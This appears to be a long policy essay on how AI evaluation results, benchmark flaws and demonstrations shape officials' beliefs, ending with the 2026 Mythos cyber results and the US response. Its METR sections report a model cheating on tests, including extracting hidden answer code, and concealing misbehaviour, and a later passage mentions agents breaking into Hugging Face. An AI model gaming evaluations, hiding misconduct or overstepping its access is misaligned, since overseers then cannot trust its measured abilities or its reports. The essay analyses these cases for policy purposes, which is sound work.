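Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested more directly how members of the public respond when they see AI succeed or fail. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 American adults worked with a simulated AI assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, and after every round they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

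How far someone should move depends on how firmly they held their first estimate. The researchers therefore asked participants at the start of each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were wrong. They converted the replies into a number, *n*, of imagined earlier rounds. A large *n* means a firmly held belief. Bayes' rule then gives the change after each answer:

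change in belief = (outcome − belief before the answer) / (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *t* is the number of answers the person has seen, including the latest. If someone starts at 60% with an *n* of 4 and the AI's first answer is correct, their estimate should rise by (1 − 0.6)/(4 + 1), or 8 percentage points, to 68%. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula implies, which would put this person at 64%.

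Unlike the one-third weight that Brazilian officials gave to research, this result has a standard of comparison, so it can show whether people changed their views too little by that measure. But the standard relies on participants' predictions of their own reactions. If they overestimate how much one correct answer would impress them, the formula will give too large an expected change, and they will look more stubborn than they are.

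Biswas and colleagues also found that beliefs carried over from one task to the next. People whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher, even though the tasks had little in common and the AI's accuracy on them was very different. If officials do the same, a minister may expect too much of AI in cyber defence because a chatbot writes good speeches, or too little because it invents quotations. A test result on one task could change an official's beliefs about abilities the test did not measure.

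King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University compared personal experience of AI with reading about it. In February 2023 they recruited American workers on an online platform for small paid jobs, and 1,502 completed the study. They told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a member of staff had. They also chose at random which workers got the better-paid task they preferred and which were told they were less suited to it. Everyone actually did the same work, reading eight expert comments and rating how positive they were.

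Workers were also randomly assigned to read mostly favourable comments about AI's effects on society, mostly unfavourable ones, or comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked them whether government should use algorithms instead of people for decisions such as where to send police patrols.

Having an algorithm as a boss did not detectably change these views, whether it had treated the worker well or badly. The workers had noticed it, since those with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the task. The comments did change views. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Workers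 who initially opposed AI in government also became more favourable to it after reading about its benefits. The comments had little effect on support for using AI in decisions about punishing individuals, such as parole.

Officials could similarly use AI every day without changing their views on AI policy. But the workers experienced only a decision about their pay and never watched an AI system do something they had thought impossible. The experts' comments covered possible consequences of AI, such as greater accuracy or racial bias, and included no test results. The experiment is therefore better evidence that information affects people's policy views than that a demonstration or a score would.

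*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examines how arguments about the danger of AI affected an audience's views. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

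About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median moved up one range. The average rose by only 6 percentage points, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

The 15 people who had heard a little about the topic before changed their estimates most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, though that is too few people to mean much. Bayes' rule would predict a difference in this direction, since the experts had probably heard the arguments before.

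The audience was far from sceptical before the talk. Its average estimate was about 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16%. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, the second survey followed immediately, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. Some listeners may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour of discussion, although the survey was anonymous. The study shows that estimates can rise during an evening among people who chose to come, but officials who doubt the whole subject probably would not have come.

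### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned officials to see an AI evaluation result and then measured their beliefs. Such an experiment is feasible, and its design could draw on the studies of officials and of the public.

The researchers would first ask officials for their starting beliefs. Officials would estimate the longest software task that the best AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. They would also estimate how likely this figure is to pass a stated level by the end of next year, and how likely serious harm from AI is within ten years. Finally, they would say whether they support a specific policy, such as compulsory testing of new models, and whether their main doubt about AI warnings concerns the capability, the danger or the motives of the people giving them.

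To judge whether officials later changed their views too little or too much, the researchers would need to know how strong the officials thought the evidence was. They could list several possible test results and ask officials how probable each would be if AI were improving as fast as its developers claim, and how probable if it were not. Dividing the first probability by the second would give an official's likelihood ratio for that result. Listing several results would keep the real one from standing out.

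The researchers would then divide the officials at random into four groups.

| Group | What the officials see | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A page about how governments buy software | Showing how answers change without the result |
| Score | A recent model's evaluation result as a single figure | Testing whether a bare result changes beliefs |
| Score with explanation | The same figure, the number of tasks behind it, how the testers reached it and the results of earlier models | Testing whether an explanation makes the change larger or longer-lasting |
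| Demonstration | A short recording of the same model completing one of the test tasks | Testing whether watching a success changes beliefs more than a figure does |

If the developer and a government institute had both obtained the same result, the researchers could also randomly vary which one they named as the source. This would not require deceiving the officials, because both attributions would be true. Officials who distrust AI companies should respond more when the institute is named.

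Everyone would answer the questions again immediately and six weeks later, the interval at which Nakajima found that a bare number had lost most of its effect. A different organisation could send the later survey, as in the experiment with online workers, so that officials would feel less pressure to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Any news about AI in the meantime would reach all four groups alike. The researchers could also invite all the officials to a briefing, as Schiff and Schiff did, and later check which bills the officials sponsored. This would record attention, belief, policy position and action for the same people.

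The number of officials needed depends on how much their answers vary. With the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the number in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference to detect)²

If officials' probability estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a study needs 392 officials per group to detect a difference of 5 points. Adjusting for starting beliefs could halve that to 196, if those beliefs account for half of the variation in later answers. If 40% of officials did not answer the six-week survey, the study would have to start with about 327 per group, or roughly 1,300 in all. Nakajima recruited more education officials than that, so recruiting this many from state and local government is realistic.

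Testing whether capability sceptics respond differently from other officials would be much harder. If half of the officials were sceptics, detecting a 5-point difference between the shifts in the two groups' views would take about four times as many people, or more than 5,000, which is over two-thirds of the number of state legislative offices that Schiff and Schiff emailed. Recruiting only sceptics would be more practical, and would show whether evaluation results change their minds but not whether other officials respond differently.

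## The steps from a test result to a changed view

An evaluation result supports a policy only as part of a longer argument, and an official can reject that argument at several points. Suppose an adviser tells Dana Whitlock, the fictional deputy director, that a new AI model completed 80% of a set of hacking tasks, so her ministry should pay for a security review of the tax system's software. The adviser's argument relies on six premises.

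| Premise | In Whitlock's case | Who can reasonably stop here |
|---|---|---|
| The published figure is accurate | The model did complete 80% of the tasks | Motive sceptics |
| The tester is trustworthy | The testers were free to publish a result the company disliked | Motive sceptics |
| The score measures the capability it is named for | The tasks required hacking skill, and the model had not memorised the answers | Capability sceptics |
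| The capability carries over to real conditions | The model could break into software that people are defending | Capability sceptics |
| The capability matters for something the official is responsible for | Criminals could use the model to do serious damage to the tax system | Danger sceptics, and officials with other duties |
| Some action is worth its cost | The review would prevent enough damage to justify its price | People who accept the risk but expect the remedy to do more harm |

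If Whitlock gives each of the first five premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or 33%. She can therefore think each step is probably right but the argument as a whole is probably wrong. That would not prove the tax system safe, because a faulty test can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it, and the system may need a review for other reasons.

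### Reporting and trust

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a blog post comparing the model's scores with those of its rivals. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, checked archived copies of the post and found that five of the measures had changed within about three hours. Astra's listed hallucination rate (how often it made things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. The listed score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, dropped from 87.8% to 78% before settling at 83%, so Astra's lead briefly grew from about 10 points to about 20.

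Some changes helped rivals, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a medical test. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

The post also stated that each score was the model's highest across all effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering. Picking the best of several noisy results pushes a score up. If a model is equally good at six settings, and each measured score varies around the true one with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. An error of that size could reverse a close ranking between two companies but is too small to make a weak model look strong.

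Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. The difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about two answers on a test of 100 questions, which could be luck, but 220 answers on a test of 10,000. People who distrust a company's motives can reasonably ignore a lead of a few points that it reports for its own product, but they would need another reason to ignore a large gain measured by outsiders.

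Outside testers have ties to the companies too. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

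A veto like this weakens reassuring reports more than worrying ones. If a company can block bad news, outsiders can't tell whether good news means the model is safe or that a worrying report was blocked. Some bad news has appeared despite the veto. METR's account included the finding that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, and someone sceptical of motives has little reason to doubt it.

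A company can also fund the test used to measure its own models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the development of FrontierMath and had apparently told Epoch AI, which compiled it, to keep this quiet until OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. In that demonstration, o3 scored just over 25%, while other models scored less than 2%. The funding does not show that the score was wrong, but people who heard the score should have known about the funding. Rivals' later results offer some reassurance, since Fable 5.1 scored 83% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

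### What the score measures

In the Stanford policy brief *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise officials to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and has no open-ended questions. It provides very little evidence of general reasoning ability.

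The brief distinguishes things a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. For abstract qualities, an official has to ask whether the test covers enough cases, agrees with established measures and gives similar results in other settings. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of GPQA as subjective and do not say how much evidence of this kind is enough, so a determined sceptic of AI capabilities could always ask for a test of one more kind of reasoning.

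Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a result can depend on the test's set-up. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple grid games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. On the day the model launched, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

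The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for all models, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. These features preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long records.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
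|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with OpenAI's memory features on and reasoning effort set to none than at maximum effort without those features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already criticised the official harness in July for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. With the memory features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

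Both harnesses measure something useful. ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal interface allows fair comparisons, and that a truly general AI should be able to manage its own notes. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its customers. An accountant who cannot keep her working papers will do worse than usual. Her employer would learn little from testing her that way, but the test might fairly compare two accountants' memories.

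An official who wants to know how far AI improved between the two models should therefore compare Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, because both come from the standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. Many outlets, including The Next Web by its own admission, instead compared 99.9% with 7.8%. The 99.9% figure is better for judging what people can do with Astra today, because any developer can use the memory features. Neither figure shows that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and ARC Prize does not claim that it has. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

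METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on METR's software tasks. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
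| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A hypothetical model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester leaves out the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. Based on these tasks alone, the same behaviour could therefore put the model's horizon below, above or at exactly 16 hours.

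Counting cheating as failure makes sense to an employer, who wants the work done as requested. A security official might care more that the model could find and exploit a flaw in the test, though doing so doesn't show that it could have done the task honestly. METR considered none of the three figures robust. The lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

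METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An official who accepts the conclusion therefore relies partly on the company's own figures, and a sceptic of the company's motives would object to that.

Mistakes in a test can also go unnoticed for a long time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model passes by writing a fix that satisfies hidden automatic checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently and judged 82 of them (59.4%) to be seriously flawed. One problem's checks required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so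 correct fixes failed.

Flaws like that make scores too low. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But OpenAI also found an error that makes scores too high. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems, evidently because they had been trained on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

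OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the test's 731 tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the test.

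This can happen because some checks are loose enough to pass an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

A capability sceptic can fairly reject 80.3% as a measure of coding ability, but dismissing the whole improvement is harder. The pass rate rose by 57 points, and the broken tasks could account for at most about 30 of them. The other 27 or more came from tasks that OpenAI considers sound, though copying may explain some of those too. Errors in benchmark results can also affect the law, since the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to help classify the risk of AI models, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out.

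### From the test to real conditions

A sound test may still be a poor guide to what happens outside it. US naval officers raised this objection to the 1921 bombing tests, in which the target ships lay at anchor and nobody fired back. For AI, some of the best evidence on this question comes from biology, where models outperform experts on written tests and officials worry that the models could help an amateur make a virus.

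*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

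The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI, or about 21 people, and 12% without it.

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work to the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

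However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

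The trial supports capability sceptics who doubted that high scores on written tests would mean much practical help for beginners. It doesn't show that AI gave no help, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst case. A trained biologist might get far more help from the same models because she could spot their mistakes.

The trial also does not measure what later models can do. Nearly eight months passed between the first laboratory session and publication. Tests that reproduce real conditions take time to run, so officials often have to choose between realistic evidence about older models and less realistic evidence about current ones.

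People who distrust the motives behind a study might question a reassuring result as well as an alarming one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. They registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, which would have made it hard to bias the result.

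### Accepting the capability but doubting the danger

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that demonstrations won't change the minds of many people who doubt that AI is dangerous. After any alarming demonstration, someone who understands the system well can look at its code and training data and say it was obviously going to behave that way. Since nothing surprised them, they see no reason to change their view.

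Byrnes suspects that some of these people are mistaking hindsight for foresight. But he thinks that people underestimate the danger of AI for different reasons, and that demonstrating what an algorithm does can correct only mistaken beliefs about algorithms. A person may instead be too optimistic about how people and institutions will behave, believing, for example, that nobody would be foolish enough to run a system that could kill many people, or that a government would stop anyone who tried. Byrnes therefore thinks demonstrations are worth trying but will persuade only some sceptics.

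One person who replied to him argued more narrowly that capability demonstrations can convince only people who doubt AI's capabilities. Demonstrations of AI pursuing harmful aims might convince people who expect advanced AI to be kind, but they may be unimpressed if someone told the system to misbehave. Nobody can safely stage a demonstration for people who believe that humans will always keep control.

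In another reply, a commenter blamed weak demonstrations, arguing that a person who laughs at the idea that a small piece of metal could hurt them from a distance would change their mind after someone shot an apple out of their hand. Byrnes agreed that some demonstrations would work on some people, but held that no demonstration short of a real disaster could refute the belief that institutions would step in. The commenter replied that the remaining question was a practical one about how many decision-makers a demonstration would influence and how much effort it would take.

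A danger sceptic in the same discussion said he would change his mind if an AI developed certain dangerous behaviour naturally, which he considered very unlikely. Seeing an AI pursue a goal that someone had given it would not persuade him. This is reasonable under Bayes' rule, since a result that someone fully expected has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But anyone can claim afterwards to have expected a result. Asking sceptics to write down their predictions before a demonstration would show whether they had.

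Incidents can still test beliefs about institutions. An official who believed that AI companies always keep their systems contained had reason to reconsider after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The same official might take some comfort in OpenAI's disclosing the incident and tightening its controls.

Evidence about a model's behaviour can be hard to interpret, even for experts. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It was fairly reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Someone sceptical of the dangers could take the same drop as evidence of safety, and a worried researcher as evidence of concealment. Test scores alone would not settle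 their disagreement. METR thinks that would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

### How much evidence to wait for

The last premise is that some action is worth its cost. An official should act if the chance that the risk is real, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, is greater than the cost of acting. The chance at which acting breaks even is therefore:

break-even chance = cost of acting / loss that acting would prevent

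The same test result can justify an inexpensive response but not an expensive one. Suppose that, if the adviser is right, a break-in will cost Whitlock's ministry $100 million unless it spends $5 million on a review. The review is worth the money if the chance of a break-in is above 5%, so the 33% she gives to the first five premises is more than enough. If preventing the break-in instead required replacing the tax software for $60 million, she would need to be at least 60% sure, and she should wait for better evidence.

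Governments often have to decide before good evidence exists, a problem the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarises it, they can act quickly on limited evidence, which could hold back innovation, or wait and perhaps intervene too late. The report, which Inside Privacy says had more than 100 expert authors and came out on 3 February, does not recommend specific policies.

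*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that officials who wait for evidence before acting may never get it. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also focus more on harms that are easy to measure. A good safety record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

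They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation by stressing scientific doubt. The comparison shows that an industry can misuse such calls, but it does not show that a particular person who asks for evidence is wrong or insincere. Tobacco researchers already had people with lung cancer to study, whereas some of the disputed AI harms have never happened.

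Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, for example by banning some uses. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or pay for independent risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation, which costs less and produces the missing evidence. Of the 15 measures they list, they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while the UK and the US had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

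Casper and colleagues were partly responding to a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and others argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues complained that the article's recommendations were vague and that five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Many of the seventeen also wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, July 2025), which argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to speed up research.

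The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Both want governments to help produce evidence, and both accept that costly restrictions need more evidence than reporting rules do. They could still disagree about what counts as good evidence. *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Beckwith, 2025), a summary of the *Science* article, notes that the standard varies across areas of AI policy. In an article for Stanford HAI, a university research institute, the *Science* authors suggest that governments help experts reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain, though they expect this to be difficult.

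One objection to acting early, raised in the discussion of Byrnes's argument, is that if officials reward warnings without evidence, people will have an incentive to invent risks, and nothing will favour true warnings over false ones. This objection is stronger against bans than against reporting rules, because the information companies report could show whether a warning is true.

Another objection is that reporting rules may cost more than their supporters expect. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork for some companies practically negligible, but they do not measure it. They reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, such as assessing risks. Some worry that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones, but Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

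That answer might not satisfy Whitlock, who opposes licences because she thinks they protect the largest companies. But a registration rule limited to very expensive models would mainly affect those companies. She could support it without changing her mind about licences, and she would learn from it which firms were building such models.

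## The Mythos results and the US and UK governments, 2026

In April 2026, the US government had to decide how to respond to early evidence that an AI model could carry out cyberattacks. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic, which had built the model, and some of the officials who heard it had opposed regulating AI. Over the next eight months, the government warned banks, set up voluntary reviews of new models and signed an accord with six companies, but did not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Much of what we know about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials.

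### Before Mythos

On 20 March, the White House published a four-page framework and asked Congress to pass a national AI law. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, wrote the framework, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The White House also asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported. The framework is non-binding, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, so it shows the administration's position but changed no rules.

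Sacks had warned that any regulation could hold back American companies in their race with China. Vice President JD Vance had also championed deregulation, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. But the framework said that government agencies should have the technical capacity to understand what the most advanced models can do and how that affects national security, as GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* points out. The administration could therefore take an interest in test results while still opposing new rules.

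It was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove it from military work. The National Security Agency (NSA) kept working with Anthropic anyway, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

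### What the tests measured

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it limited access to about 40 companies so that they could fix their software first.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had early access to Mythos. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial site. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos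 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best | Never | 16 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, later version, May | 6 of 10 attempts | Not stated | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 attempts | Not stated | Never |

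How large the advance looks depends on which result an official reads. Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which suggests a sudden break, but the average number of steps completed rose by a little over a third. The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good models with success rates near 45% would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

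The simulated networks had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with network access. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. These results are therefore stronger evidence of danger to a small hospital than to a large bank with a full-time security team.

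### Warnings in April

On Tuesday 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about Mythos. They arranged the meeting at short notice, according to *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times. Reuters also gives 7 April as the date, but GZERO Media puts the meeting three days later. Reuters' account in Business Standard, *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026), says that most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings.

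AISI's published results could not have prompted this meeting, since the post describing them refers back to the announcement, though AISI may have shared them privately. Anthropic had also discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials before the release, so its account was probably an important part of what they knew.

Some of the agencies involved could not check that account themselves. The Federal Reserve had no access to Mythos for at least three months after the warning, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). In April, the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity had no access either. Warning the banks was still reasonable, since a meeting is a very small burden compared with the damage from a successful attack on a major bank.

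Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported for Semafor that threats to the systems banks use to send money helped trigger Bessent's concern about AI. Payments were already part of his job, so he could worry about them without believing that AI might escape human control.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, publicly described the situation as urgent. He told Fox News that the government's precautions included having Anthropic hold off on releasing Mythos publicly until officials had worked everything out (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026, *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*). Anthropic had already announced that it would not release the model publicly.

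Vance's reaction is the best-documented case of a sceptic of AI regulation becoming worried. After a White House briefing, he called the heads of the largest AI companies and told them that models like Mythos could disrupt banks, hospitals and water plants in small towns whose local governments were not equipped to respond. People familiar with the call described him as alarmed and said the briefing had contributed to his concern, according to *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint.

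The briefing may not have been the only cause. TheWrap notes that, in the week of Vance's call, Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside supplier. This was an incident rather than a test result, and it would have undermined any assumption that Anthropic could keep the model away from attackers. Public accounts do not show how much each contributed or exactly what the briefing contained.

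Sacks, by contrast, said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos like "some existential threat", and that it was not one if everyone did what they were supposed to do, which meant using the new AI tools to strengthen their defences. He was a danger sceptic here, since his advice assumed that the tools could find flaws. He and Vance disagreed largely about whether defenders would act in time. A large bank can pay specialists to find and repair flaws before attackers find them, but a water plant with one part-time technician may not be able to. AISI's finding about weakly defended networks supports Vance on this point, though it doesn't show how quickly such places could improve their defences.

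### From a draft order to a voluntary review

By early May, the White House was considering an executive order to create formal oversight of the most advanced models. It had asked Anthropic to stop giving more organisations access to Mythos and had put Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, in charge of the response. Some officials thought the administration was overreacting and reversing its own policy.

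Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May, with technology executives as guests, but cancelled the ceremony. He said he disliked parts of the order and thought it could threaten America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something only "doomers" wanted.

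Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also required agencies to develop a secret benchmark for hacking ability, which the NSA would use to decide which models were powerful enough for the government to examine before release. Companies could choose whether to take part, and the order ruled out compulsory licensing.

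The main known concession to the order's critics was to cut the government's time to examine a model from up to 90 days in the May draft to up to 30 in the signed order. Lennett calls the drafts nearly identical, whereas Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, describes the May version as broader. Both descriptions are hard to check because the White House never released the May draft. Senator Bernie Sanders said the signed order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that it was truly voluntary and warned that such orders could give officials more control over AI.

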